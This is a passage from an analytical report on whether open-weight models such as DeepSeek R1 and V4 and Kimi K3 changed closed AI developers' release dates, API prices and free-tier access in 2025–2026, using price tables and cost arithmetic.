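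Altman's promise to pull up releases doesn't settle whether OpenAI brought o3-mini forward. In the post, which BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025) reproduces, he praises R1 for what it delivers at its price and predicts that OpenAI will deliver much better models, but he names no product. The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’* dates the post to Monday night, 27 January, in the United States. By then o3-mini was only three or four days from launch, so there was little room to bring it forward unless OpenAI had already moved the date during the previous week. Altman also had reason to reassure people. DeepSeek's chat app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in the US App Store, and its success had wiped $1 trillion off share prices, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's o3-mini is here and available to all users*.

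OpenAI launched no earlier than the date Altman gave in December. His January post said "a couple of weeks", so the launch was a week early if he meant three weeks and not early at all if he meant two. R1 seems to have brought the launch forward by a few days at most. It may instead have prevented a delay, which is plausible given how OpenAI and Google treated their other target dates that winter.

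The claim that R1 brought forward the launch of o3-mini is graded "inferred by commentators" on the scale used for the Llama 3.1 cases, because OpenAI had already announced the plan. Some commentators were sceptical, including BGR, which wrote shortly before the launch that the release should go ahead on schedule and was not necessarily related to R1. The grade covers only the date, and R1 could still have influenced other terms, such as free access.

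### What moved between February and April 2025

If Altman's promise changed OpenAI's launch schedule, the change should appear in the few months after he made it. The table also lists the main launches by Google and Anthropic in that period.

| Launch | Earlier plan on record | Actual date in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | None known | 2 February | Unknown |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, general availability (Google) | January | 5 February | At least 5 days late |
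| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | None known | 24 February | Unknown |
| Full o3 (OpenAI) | Shortly after o3-mini; February or March | 16 April | At least 16 days late |

Deep research, an agent built on o3 that searches the web and writes reports, is a better candidate for acceleration than o3-mini. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) came out five days after Altman's post, and Techzine connected the two. No earlier date contradicts the connection, but without one nobody can say how much time OpenAI gained, if any. Altman did not say which releases he meant, so the grade is "dated only". Techzine also described a busy week in which OpenAI had introduced o3-mini and Operator, an agent that carries out tasks. That many launches close together could equally reflect a fast general pace.

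In February, however, Altman cancelled the full version of o3 as a separate product and said OpenAI would build parts of it into GPT-5. He said OpenAI's range of models had become too complicated, according to TweakTown's *Sam Altman backpedals on release of o3, shortly after de-hyping 'superintelligence' claims*. On 4 April he reversed the decision, writing that OpenAI would release o3 and the smaller o4-mini in a couple of weeks and GPT-5 a few months later. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delaying GPT-5 launch 'for a few months'* (2025) quotes his reasons: OpenAI could make GPT-5 much better than it had first thought, combining everything was harder than expected, and the company wanted enough computing capacity for the demand. He did not mention DeepSeek, but Fortune's report on the o3 launch (2025) described it as part of the pressure on OpenAI to show that it still led.

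OpenAI released o3, its strongest reasoning model, 75 days after o3-mini. This was late by its December plan, which was to release o3 "shortly after" o3-mini. It was early by its February plan, under which customers would have had to wait for GPT-5, which arrived in August, to get what o3 could do. But OpenAI made the February plan after R1 came out, so only the December plan can show what it would have done without R1.

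Altman was more specific about DeepSeek's effect when a Reddit user asked whether it had changed his plans for future models. Fortune (2025) reported on 1 February that he called R1 a very good model and said OpenAI would still produce better ones but would have a smaller lead than in previous years. A chief executive gains little by admitting this, so the admission is more credible than the promise to bring releases forward. But OpenAI's lead could also shrink because rivals improved faster, even if its own launch dates stayed the same.

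### Google and Anthropic after R1

Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash later than planned. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, a December 2024 post by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the leaders of its AI division, Google DeepMind, Google planned to make the model generally available in January, "along with more model sizes". Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.0*, announced its general availability on 5 February, together with an experimental Pro model and a preview of Flash-Lite, which they called Google's most cost-efficient model yet. Flash-Lite appeared sixteen days after R1, but this timing is weak evidence of a response to DeepSeek, because Google had promised more sizes before R1 was released and the whole launch was late.

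Google's leaders said publicly and to staff that they saw no reason to change course. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, called the claim that DeepSeek had spent under $6 million on its system "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*). When employees asked about DeepSeek at a company meeting, he described its work as impressive but said Google had more efficient models and was "very calm and confident" in its strategy (PYMNTS, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis ‘Calm and Confident’ About AI Strategy*). Pichai praised the DeepSeek team to investors and argued that falling costs would make more uses of AI feasible (CRN, 2025, *Google Q4 2024 Earnings*). Executives would probably say such things even if they were worried, so the missed date is better evidence.

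Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from January 2025, that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly what anyone following the industry should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling by about a factor of four a year. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built, was also somewhat weaker than the American models it resembled, and he estimated that this lowered the cost by another factor of two. A model like V3 could therefore cost an eighth as much to train as a year-old American model and still be on trend. R1 then added a second stage of training that, in his view, essentially replicated OpenAI's o1.

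If he was right, Anthropic had little reason to rearrange its launches, because it could have planned for a competitor that arrived on trend. He proposed stricter American controls on chip exports to China and wrote nothing about rescheduling Anthropic's own releases. He was also the head of a competing company, arguing for a policy he had already supported.

He also wrote that V3, a month earlier, was the release that should have attracted attention, and that Anthropic had noticed it. This complicates the timing test. If DeepSeek influenced Anthropic's plans, the influence may have begun in December 2024, and a comparison of dates before and after R1 would miss it. (It makes no difference for o3-mini, because Altman had named the end of January before V3 came out.)

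Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, five weeks after R1. The model could answer at once or reason for longer. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning model can think* (2025) presented it as a challenge to OpenAI and DeepSeek. Nobody can show that the launch date moved without an earlier plan to compare it with. But Amodei's essay indicates that Anthropic was already working on training models to reason, since it lists Anthropic among the companies that had found that such training improved results in mathematics and coding.

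### A closed rival and the "code red"

OpenAI's reaction to Google's Gemini 3 in late 2025 is a useful comparison because Gemini 3 is a closed model. On 1 December, about two weeks after Google released it, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to employees. He told them OpenAI would put more resources into improving ChatGPT and delay other projects, including its advertising plans, according to Fortune (2025), citing The Information. Keegan, in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that Altman had also paused work on the video app Sora. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

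The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, wrote that the memo had reportedly redirected teams to speed up development in response to Gemini 3. Fortune reported that Altman also told staff in the memo that a new reasoning model would come out the following week and that it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI had evidently built and tested the model before the reorganisation could have had any effect, so it is hard to credit the "code red" with the launch date.

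Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, likewise told reporters that the "code red" helped with the release of GPT-5.2 but was not the reason it came that week, according to *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025). She added that the company had worked on the model for many months. Selected customers, including Notion, Shopify and Zoom, had been trying it for several weeks. Kahn infers that OpenAI finished the model before the memo, which seems right. It is less clear whether OpenAI finished it before Gemini 3 came out, because Google released that model only about three weeks before GPT-5.2.

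The release dates of GPT-5.2 and o3-mini may each have moved by a few days or not at all. There is much stronger evidence that OpenAI changed its conduct in other ways after Gemini 3 than after R1. After Gemini 3, Altman gave the reason in an internal memo, which was not written to impress customers, and he postponed products that were meant to earn money. After R1, he wrote a cheerful public post, and the full o3 then came out late.

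This doesn't prove that closed rivals generally influence OpenAI more than open ones do, because Google also had wider distribution, which has little to do with whether a model's weights are open. It put Gemini 3 into products with billions of users on the day it launched. DeepSeek briefly had the most popular free app, but it had no search engine or phone operating system to keep people using its model.

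The "code red" also delayed launches. A company has a limited number of engineers and chips, so hurrying one product in response to a rival will probably delay another. Counting only the early launches therefore overestimates how much competition speeds a company up.

### GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4, one day apart

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, one day before DeepSeek published V4. These dates alone don't show that OpenAI brought its launch forward in response to V4. Showing that would require evidence that OpenAI knew V4 was about to appear and had planned to release GPT-5.5 later.

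Closed and open launches often fall this close together by chance. In Björkegren's list, major open releases came about once every 42 days. If a closed developer picks a launch day at random, the chance that at least one open release falls on that day, the day before or the day after is 1 − e^(−3/42), or about 7%. Over ten launches, the chance that this happens at least once is about 51%. The chance is probably higher in 2026, because more companies now publish strong open models than the list covers.

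OpenAI also had no obvious need to release its flagship before V4. Even by DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was only about as good as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI was already selling. OpenAI might still have timed its launch for attention, to avoid sharing the headlines. DeepSeek could have chosen the day after GPT-5.5 for the same reason, since a company with finished weights can publish them whenever it likes.

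### Launches held back in 2026

Companies delay launches for different reasons, and sometimes the model isn't ready. In August 2026, Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule while OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing much stronger models, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Moonshot had also started selling its open Kimi K3 in July. With both closed and open rivals to worry about, Google would presumably have launched if it had had a model it was satisfied with.

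A developer can also release a model in stages, or reserve some uses for approved customers, as OpenAI does for cybersecurity through its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme. OpenAI says the scheme should make defensive work easier while preventing uses such as writing malware, stealing data or testing systems without permission. Approved users must still follow the ordinary usage policies. The company also committed $10 million in API credits to teams doing defensive work.

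Open-weight models limit what such restrictions can achieve, because anyone can download them without applying for access. The restrictions still withhold something valuable for now, since Kimi K3 fell well short of the strongest American models in the joint American and British cyberattack tests. Barry estimates that open models trail by six to seven months on cyber skills, which suggests roughly how long such a restriction can keep a capability from becoming widely available. Defenders could use those months to find and fix weaknesses, so a temporary restriction may be worthwhile.

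In mid-September 2026, Amodei went further and published a plan for a coordinated effort to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow work on the most advanced models. Altman publicly supported it. On 22 September, their companies released new models within hours of each other (Forlini and Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

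The two companies were not quite contradicting themselves. Forlini and Nolan note that these were cheaper models rather than a major step up in capability, and that Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same tier of safeguards in cybersecurity, biology and AI development previously reserved for the more advanced Fable 5.1. But the episode shows how narrow the proposal is. Customers who might switch to an open model mostly want something good enough at a low price, and a company can keep competing for them while it slows work on its best models. Forlini and Nolan list cheap open-weight models among the pressures behind the September launches.

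A common objection to any slowdown is that the developers of open models would not wait. The lags measured so far allow a rough estimate of how soon open models would catch up. Suppose they trail closed models by *L* months and both have been improving at the same rate. If closed developers slow to a fraction *f* of that rate and open developers do not slow, open models catch up after *L*/(1 − *f*) months. With Epoch AI's average lag of four months, open models would catch up in four months if closed developers stopped completely, and in eight if closed developers halved their pace. With a lag of six and a half months, as on cyber skills, they would catch up in thirteen months at half pace.

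A slowdown that only closed developers join faces real difficulties. Once an open model with the same capability has been released, closed developers can no longer keep that capability out of circulation by holding back, and they lose customers if they try. A closed developer can also withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, whereas nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

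The calculation assumes, however, that open developers can keep up their pace without help from closed models, and they may not be able to. After R1 came out, OpenAI said it was working with Microsoft to identify two accounts it believed had distilled its models. Distilling a model means training a smaller or cheaper one on its answers. Engadget notes that OpenAI did not explicitly name DeepSeek, though David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done this. If open developers learn partly from closed models, slower closed releases would slow the open ones too, and the lead would last longer than the formula implies.

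Chips might also hold open developers back. In his 2025 essay, Amodei predicted that several companies would be able to produce good reasoning models only briefly, because the cost of the new training stage would rise. He also argued that only well-enforced export controls could keep Chinese companies from getting the millions of chips they would eventually need. His prediction about reasoning models has not held up well so far. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro came out sooner after the closed models they matched than R1 had. A slowdown would therefore be risky if it depended on open developers falling behind by themselves.

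Closed developers, as well as open ones, may launch a model when a rival holds back. Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT, and held it back for fear of starting an arms race. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). This is his own account, and it reflects well on Anthropic. OpenAI, also a closed developer, launched ChatGPT in November 2022. An agreement among a few closed developers could prevent a repeat, since each could see whether the others were complying. It would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek unless they joined.

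## Price cuts for developers

Prices have changed much more than launch dates. In June 2026 OpenAI announced its cheapest new model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Three months later it launched Luna's successor at $0.10 and $0.50. Anthropic had also made several of its models cheaper to use by then, and many reporters credited Chinese open-weight models for the lower prices. But OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing with each other for customers, and both said their models had become cheaper to run.

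### What counts as a price cut

Strictly speaking, a price cut is a lower price for the same model, so customers pay less without changing anything. Other changes get similar headlines. A developer can launch a successor that costs less than the model it replaces, but customers save only if they switch, and they first have to check that the new model does their work equally well. A developer can also offer a temporary discount or charge less for cached text, which the model has already processed in an earlier request.

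Cheaper successors and price cuts on existing models can have different causes. A successor may be cheaper simply because its developer built it to need less computing. If a company cuts the price of a model it launched three weeks ago, its costs, its customers' demand, its competitors or its view of these must have changed in those weeks.

The price of cached text matters most to people who use coding agents, programs in which a model edits files, runs tests and reads the results over many turns. The agent sends the model the whole conversation so far at every turn. The provider can store and reuse its earlier processing of that text, so it charges much less for cached text than for new input.

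The amount of repeated text grows quickly with the number of turns. If each of *n* turns adds *k* new tokens, the model processes *kn* new tokens but rereads *kn*(*n* − 1)/2. Cached text then makes up (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of all tokens, or 96% after 50 turns and 99% after 200. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, the programmer Max Woolf (2026) also puts cached text at 96% to 99% of coding agents' token spending.

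The share of the money is probably lower, because cached tokens are cheap. Suppose an agent works for 100 turns, each adding 1,500 tokens of input and 500 of output. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $10 for input, $50 for output and $1 for cached text. The 9.9 million reread tokens would cost $9.90 out of a total of $13.90, or 71%. (This assumes that the cache always works and that storing text costs nothing.)

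On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, keeping input and output prices the same but cutting the price of cached text to $0.25. The session above would then cost $6.48, or 53% less. Woolf estimates a saving of 70% to 75%, which would be right only if cached text made up nearly all of the bill.

### Prices before the summer of 2026

*DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025) reports that DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, undercutting OpenAI's o1 by more than 90% on output. It also reports that OpenAI had cut the price of its flagship model by 80% by early July 2025. That model, o3, had launched in April at five times the later price, almost three months after R1 came out. If R1 contributed to the cut, it did so slowly. The evidence is "dated only" on the scale used for the Llama 3.1 cases.

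Anthropic also charged less for newer versions of its top models. Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, according to the price tracker *LLM Pricing Trends 2026* (2026). By May 2026, Opus 4.7 cost $5 and $25, according to the Miami Herald's *Deepseek hits OpenAI, Anthropic where it hurts*.

OpenAI's flagship price then rose again. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice the input price and three times the output price of GPT-4o after its August 2024 cut. In *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) found that over three years, prices for both flagship and budget models fell and then rose.

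He found the steepest rise at Google, where prices roughly tripled each year. Among Google's small models, Gemini 1.5 Flash cost $0.075 for input and $0.30 for output after the cut of August 2024, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cost $0.25 and $1.50 by July 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*). (Willison gives the input price as $.025, evidently a misprint, since he calls a rival at $0.20 cheaper.) The newer models were far more capable, so customers got more for their money, but closed developers had raised list prices despite two years of strong open releases.

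DeepSeek launched V4 Pro in April 2026 at $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. It offered a 75% discount and announced on 22 May that the discount would be permanent, as Zhang reported in *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*. When OpenAI announced its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol five weeks later, it kept GPT-5.5's prices of $5 and $30.

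### June to September 2026

The table gives prices per million tokens of input, output and cached text, mostly from Woolf's timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Act | Before | After | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 5 | | $2 / $10 / $0.20 | Temporary launch price |
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 / $0.10 | $0.20 / $1.20 / $0.02 | Price cut |
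| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Terra (input and output only) | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | Price cut |
| 10 August | Anthropic makes Sonnet 5's launch price permanent | | $2 / $10 / $0.20 | Cancelled increase |
| 21 August | OpenAI discounts GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 / $0.50 | $4 / $20 / $0.40 | Discount for three months |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 succeeds Fable 5 | $10 / $50 / $1 | $10 / $50 / $0.25 | Cheaper cached text |
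| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol succeeds GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 / $0.40 | $2 / $10 / $0.20 | Cheaper successor |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna succeeds GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 / $0.02 | $0.10 / $0.50 / $0.01 | Cheaper successor |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 succeeds Opus 5 | $5 / $25 / $0.50 | $4 / $20 / $0.20 | Cheaper successor |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol succeeds GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 / $0.20 | $2 / $10 / $0.10 | Cheaper cached text |

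Strictly speaking, only the two changes of 30 July are lasting price cuts. OpenAI announced cuts of 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, the middle model of the family, in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). Terra's old price, calculated from the 20% cut, agrees with OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), published the day before, which put Terra at half the price of GPT-5.5.

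Woolf describes the August discount on Sol as about 20%, although by his own figures the output price fell by a third. He thinks the cheaper successor, GPT-6 Sol, performed badly for its price, and OpenAI replaced it within a week.

Other companies also competed on price. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite a little over a week before OpenAI's cuts and marketed them as more affordable models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set the price of its new Grok 4.5 at what Luna had cost before the cut, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026). Meta, which had done much to popularize open weights, launched a closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, at an aggressively low price.

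Axios called Anthropic the clearest holdout. In July Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 with a better model, Opus 5, at the same $5 and $25. By October it was also competing in the market for low-priced models. Its new small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, was about 75% cheaper to run than Haiku 4.5, according to eChai Ventures' guide for company founders, *AI agents* (2026).

### Luna and DeepSeek V4 on the same work

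Summarising a large pile of documents might use one million tokens of new input and 200,000 of output. With Luna, that job would have cost $2.20 ($1 + 0.2 × $6) on 29 July and $0.44 the next day. The table compares these costs with those of DeepSeek's two V4 models, and includes the 100-turn coding session from above (9.9 million cached tokens, 150,000 new input tokens and 50,000 output tokens).

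| Model and price in force | Document job | Coding session |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, before 30 July | $2.20 | $1.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from 30 July | $0.44 | $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 30 July | $0.20 | $0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 30 July | $0.61 | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, from 16 August (off-peak) | $0.35 | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 16 August (off-peak) | $1.06 | $0.42 |

On the document job, Luna cost more than three times as much as V4 Pro before the price cut and less than three quarters as much after it. V4 Flash still cost less than half as much as Luna.

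This ranking depends on DeepSeek's lower price for V4 Pro, which had been permanent since May and was in effect on 30 July. At the launch price, which some out-of-date price trackers still listed, the job would have cost $2.44, more than Luna cost even before its cut. A DeepSeek product page from before the August increase lists V4 Pro at $0.435 and $0.87. *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (Zieminski, 2026) reports the same figures in the company's live documentation on 5 August, and DeepSeek (2026) set 16 August as the start of its new prices.

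In the coding session, however, Luna still cost twice as much as V4 Pro after the cut, because DeepSeek charged only $0.003625 per million cached tokens, less than a fifth of Luna's new $0.02. DeepSeek had cut its price for cached tokens by 90% in April. The Next Web (2026) noted that companies' deployed agents mainly make repeated requests that reuse cached text. OpenAI's cut made Luna cheaper than V4 Pro for documents but left it more expensive for the kind of work where spending was growing fastest.

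DeepSeek then raised its prices. Its *Models & Pricing* lists V4 Flash at $0.22 and $0.66 and V4 Pro at $0.66 and $1.98. Both models' prices double during peak hours, which fall within the Chinese working day on weekdays, so American office workers mostly pay the lower rate. Even at that rate, Luna was now cheaper than V4 Pro for both kinds of work.

The cost of a task depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price per token, and one model may need many more tokens than another. Asia Times cites analysts who found that many companies end up paying more with Chinese models for this reason. V4 Flash, which DeepSeek updated the day after OpenAI cut Luna's price, seems to be an exception. The new version came within one point of Luna on the Artificial Analysis index at roughly 60% lower cost per task, according to ZURB's *The frontier just got cheap*. ZURB interprets the update as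 aimed directly at OpenAI's price cut, but DeepSeek almost certainly didn't train it in a day and didn't change its price.

### How much efficiency explains

OpenAI said it was passing on savings from making its models cheaper to run. It said GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten some of the low-level code that runs on the company's chips, which helped lower the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol had also run hundreds of experiments that made generating tokens more than 15% more efficient.

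If the two gains are separate and multiply, the cost falls to 0.80/1.15, or about 70% of what it was. That saving of about 30% is enough to cover Terra's price cut but not Luna's, which would require costs to fall by 80% for OpenAI to keep the same percentage margin.

OpenAI also credited "years of improvements" in how it builds and serves its models. Those improvements surely help explain why it could afford to sell Luna for so little, but most must already have existed when it set the original price in June, so they do not explain why the price changed five weeks later.

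OpenAI may have made a larger saving that it did not publish. *OpenAI 的大模型价格战，历史早已写过结局*, by the Chinese commentator 研外之意, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had found a way to halve the cost of running its models and was hiding the method even from most of its own staff. If that saving came on top of the 30%, costs would have fallen by 65%, still short of 80%.

The rest of the price cut presumably came out of OpenAI's margin, but OpenAI could still have been selling Luna without a loss. After a 30% saving, the new price covers the running cost if that cost had been below about 29% of the old price (0.20/0.70), which means a margin above about 71%. Software companies often earn margins that large, and OpenAI might have done so on a small model.

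研外之意 argues that investors are paying for the cuts. OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while Anthropic, which charged more, expected an operating profit in the second quarter. These are company-wide figures, so they don't show whether Luna covers its costs. Altman has said that OpenAI expects enough usage to pay for training without high margins, which is a reason to cut prices even without pressure from rivals.

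Efficiency alone also does not easily explain which prices OpenAI cut. OpenAI described the new savings in connection with Sol but left Sol's price unchanged on 30 July. It instead offered Sol customers a mode up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. Costs may have limited how much OpenAI could cut prices, but it evidently chose which ones to cut based on what customers could buy elsewhere.

### The contest with Anthropic

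On 11 June, five weeks before Moonshot put Kimi K3 on sale, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI was considering large price cuts because it expected Anthropic, another closed developer, to make them. The anonymous sources knew of the discussions and said nothing had been decided. Still, no comparable report gives an open rival as the reason for considering cuts.

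On 14 July, also before K3 launched, Altman wrote publicly that Sol was already half the price of Anthropic's Fable 5 and that OpenAI would be "happy to deliver at one-quarter of the price" (Chang, 2026, *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*). Chang mentions cheap Chinese models as a second source of pressure, but Altman compared OpenAI's price with Anthropic's.

Prices from late August on also suggest that closed developers were matching each other rather than open models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September, had the same input, output and cached prices as Fable 5, and GPT-6 Sol matched Sonnet 5 on all three. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the same input and output prices as the discounted GPT-5.6 Sol. Any one of these matches could be a coincidence, since companies like round numbers, but three in a month are hard to dismiss. None of the three models had the same prices as a competing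 open model.

Anthropic and OpenAI both announced models on 22 September. Neither could have built its models in response to the other's announcement that day, although either could have changed a price that morning. Both attributed their lower prices to efficiency, according to Forlini and Nolan. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 cost around 40% less to run than Opus 5, and OpenAI cited better caching and cheaper processing. Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, which makes spending-management software for companies, told Forlini and Nolan that the two companies were in a price war that would make it harder for both to profit from AI.

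This rivalry explains Luna's cut less well. Anthropic's cheapest model at the time, Haiku 4.5, cost $1 and $5, so OpenAI could have beaten it with a small reduction. Google was closer. At $0.20 and $1.20, Luna cost exactly 20% less than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on both input and output. (That is one coincidence rather than two. Both models charged six times as much for output as for input, so any uniform cut would have produced the same percentage for each.)

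### How much open models added

Reporters mostly attributed the price cuts to Chinese competition. A Financial Times report of 14 August, based on data from the firm Silicon Data, described OpenAI and Anthropic as cutting prices to hold off cheap Chinese models (summarised in Korean by 최 (2026), *미국 AI 기업들, 사용료 파격 인하…중국산 저가 공세에 '맞불'*). The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* said more cautiously that price pressure, especially from Chinese providers, had probably played a role. It also noted that Microsoft was promoting its own models as cheaper than OpenAI's.

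The cuts do not look like a response to Kimi K3's price, although K3's release two weeks earlier suggests a link. 凤凰网's *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, pointed out that Terra now cost less than K3, at $2 for input and $12 for output against $3 and $15. But even before the cut, Terra was cheaper than K3 on input and equal on output, and Luna already cost far less than K3. K3 undercut OpenAI's price only on Sol, and OpenAI did not change Sol's price until three weeks later.

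DeepSeek V4 is the more likely open-model cause of Luna's price cut. It competed at the same end of the market, and Woolf concludes from a chart in OpenAI's own announcement that Luna at its old price would have offered less quality for the money than V4 Pro. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later told investors that Luna had become cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. Friar compared the prices but did not say that the Chinese models had caused the cut, so the grade remains "dated only".

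The timing also fits this explanation poorly, because OpenAI launched Luna at $1 and $6 after DeepSeek had made V4 Pro's low price permanent in May. OpenAI may have overestimated what customers would pay. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* noted that such cuts often come months after a launch and that this one came after three weeks, which would fit a company correcting a mistake. Google's new Flash models, released between the launch and the cut, could have finally prompted OpenAI to lower its prices.

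No published study seems to have estimated how much an open release lowers closed developers' prices. Comparing the three GPT-5.6 models gives rough evidence, since OpenAI sold them all under the same conditions. It cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%, and left Sol's unchanged. Open competition would produce this pattern, because cheap open models were good enough to replace Luna for much of its work and were least able to replace Sol. Competition from Google's small models would also produce it, as would a wish to win customers who buy in bulk and care most about price.

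The causes may also be linked. Companies had begun using tools that automatically send easy requests to cheap open models, and by June this was putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to charge less, according to OODA Loop's *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*. If both developers expect to lose business this way, each has more reason to fear that the other will cut prices first. Open models could then have contributed to a price war in which OpenAI and Anthropic mainly copied each other's prices.

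### What customers bought and paid

Usage data might show whether open models had taken enough business to force the cuts. Open models had a large share of usage on OpenRouter. Digital Today reported that Chinese models overtook American ones there in February 2026, measured in tokens.

Few American businesses used open-source or Chinese models; Roytburg reports that only 3.6% of the companies on Ramp's platform did. OpenRouter's figure isn't directly comparable because it counts tokens, which a few heavy users can dominate, whereas Ramp's counts companies. Woolf also describes OpenRouter as the place people go for open-weight models, so its figure exaggerates their popularity elsewhere.

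Open models can strongly influence prices even with a small market share, because a seller may cut prices to keep customers who have not yet left. Some customers had real alternatives to closed models. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up that makes AI assistants, was spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll and moved all of its traffic to DeepSeek, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*.

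Ramp also measures the effective price, the average that businesses actually pay per million tokens. It fell 41% from March to early September, from $1.15 to $0.68. From 1 August alone it fell 38% at OpenAI, to $0.48, and 22% at Anthropic, to $0.90. These figures overstate the price cuts, because the average also falls when customers move to smaller models. Frontier models' share of usage dropped from 53% to 45% between early August and September, and Kharazian said companies were setting cheaper models as the default for their staff. Data from Vercel, which passes developers' requests on to many AI providers, show a similar fall. The cost per token in October was 43% of its April level, according to Woolf. Total spending through Vercel still rose.

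Open models have gained a much smaller share of spending than of traffic. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, found that Chinese models took the largest share of spending on OpenRouter in only seven of nearly thirty task categories, while American models led in most of the others. Closed developers were keeping the customers who paid most and had little reason to discount their best models. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra went on sale that September at $10 for input and $50 for output, and the input price was twice what OpenAI had charged for Sol in June.

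## Free access and visible reasoning

Most people who use ChatGPT never see an API price, because they use the free tier. When a developer offers a better model for free, it pays for the extra computing and earns nothing directly, so it limits how much each person can use. For o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) gave Plus subscribers 150 messages a day and Pro subscribers unlimited messages. It gave no figure for free users, but TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to the DeepSeek buzz* predicted they would get a handful of queries an hour.

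A popular free rival threatens OpenAI even if it takes no paying customers, because OpenAI also values its free users. When asked in March 2025 whether a site with a billion daily users or the best model would be worth more in five years, Altman chose the site, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

DeepSeek gave away both a chat app and the weights of its models. The weights let other companies host R1 and compete with OpenAI's API. Someone who wants to ask a question on a phone has little use for the weights but might well switch from ChatGPT to DeepSeek's app.

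DeepSeek's app came out on 10 January 2025, ten days before R1, and ran on the company's earlier model V3, according to Daily Sabah's *Making waves in US, China's DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on App Store*. Altman told Stratechery that DeepSeek became popular so suddenly mostly because it put a frontier model in a free tier and showed users the model's reasoning. A company can do both without publishing weights.

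DeepSeek's free app would probably have put much the same pressure on ChatGPT's free tier if its model had been closed. The open weights may have brought DeepSeek publicity, but nobody seems to have measured how many people tried the app for that reason. A change to ChatGPT's free tier can therefore be a response to DeepSeek but not to open weights.

### How free users got o3-mini

OpenAI first offered free users a reasoning model with o3-mini. The launch came after the excitement over DeepSeek, as Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) reports, but Altman had promised free access before most of that excitement.

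| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
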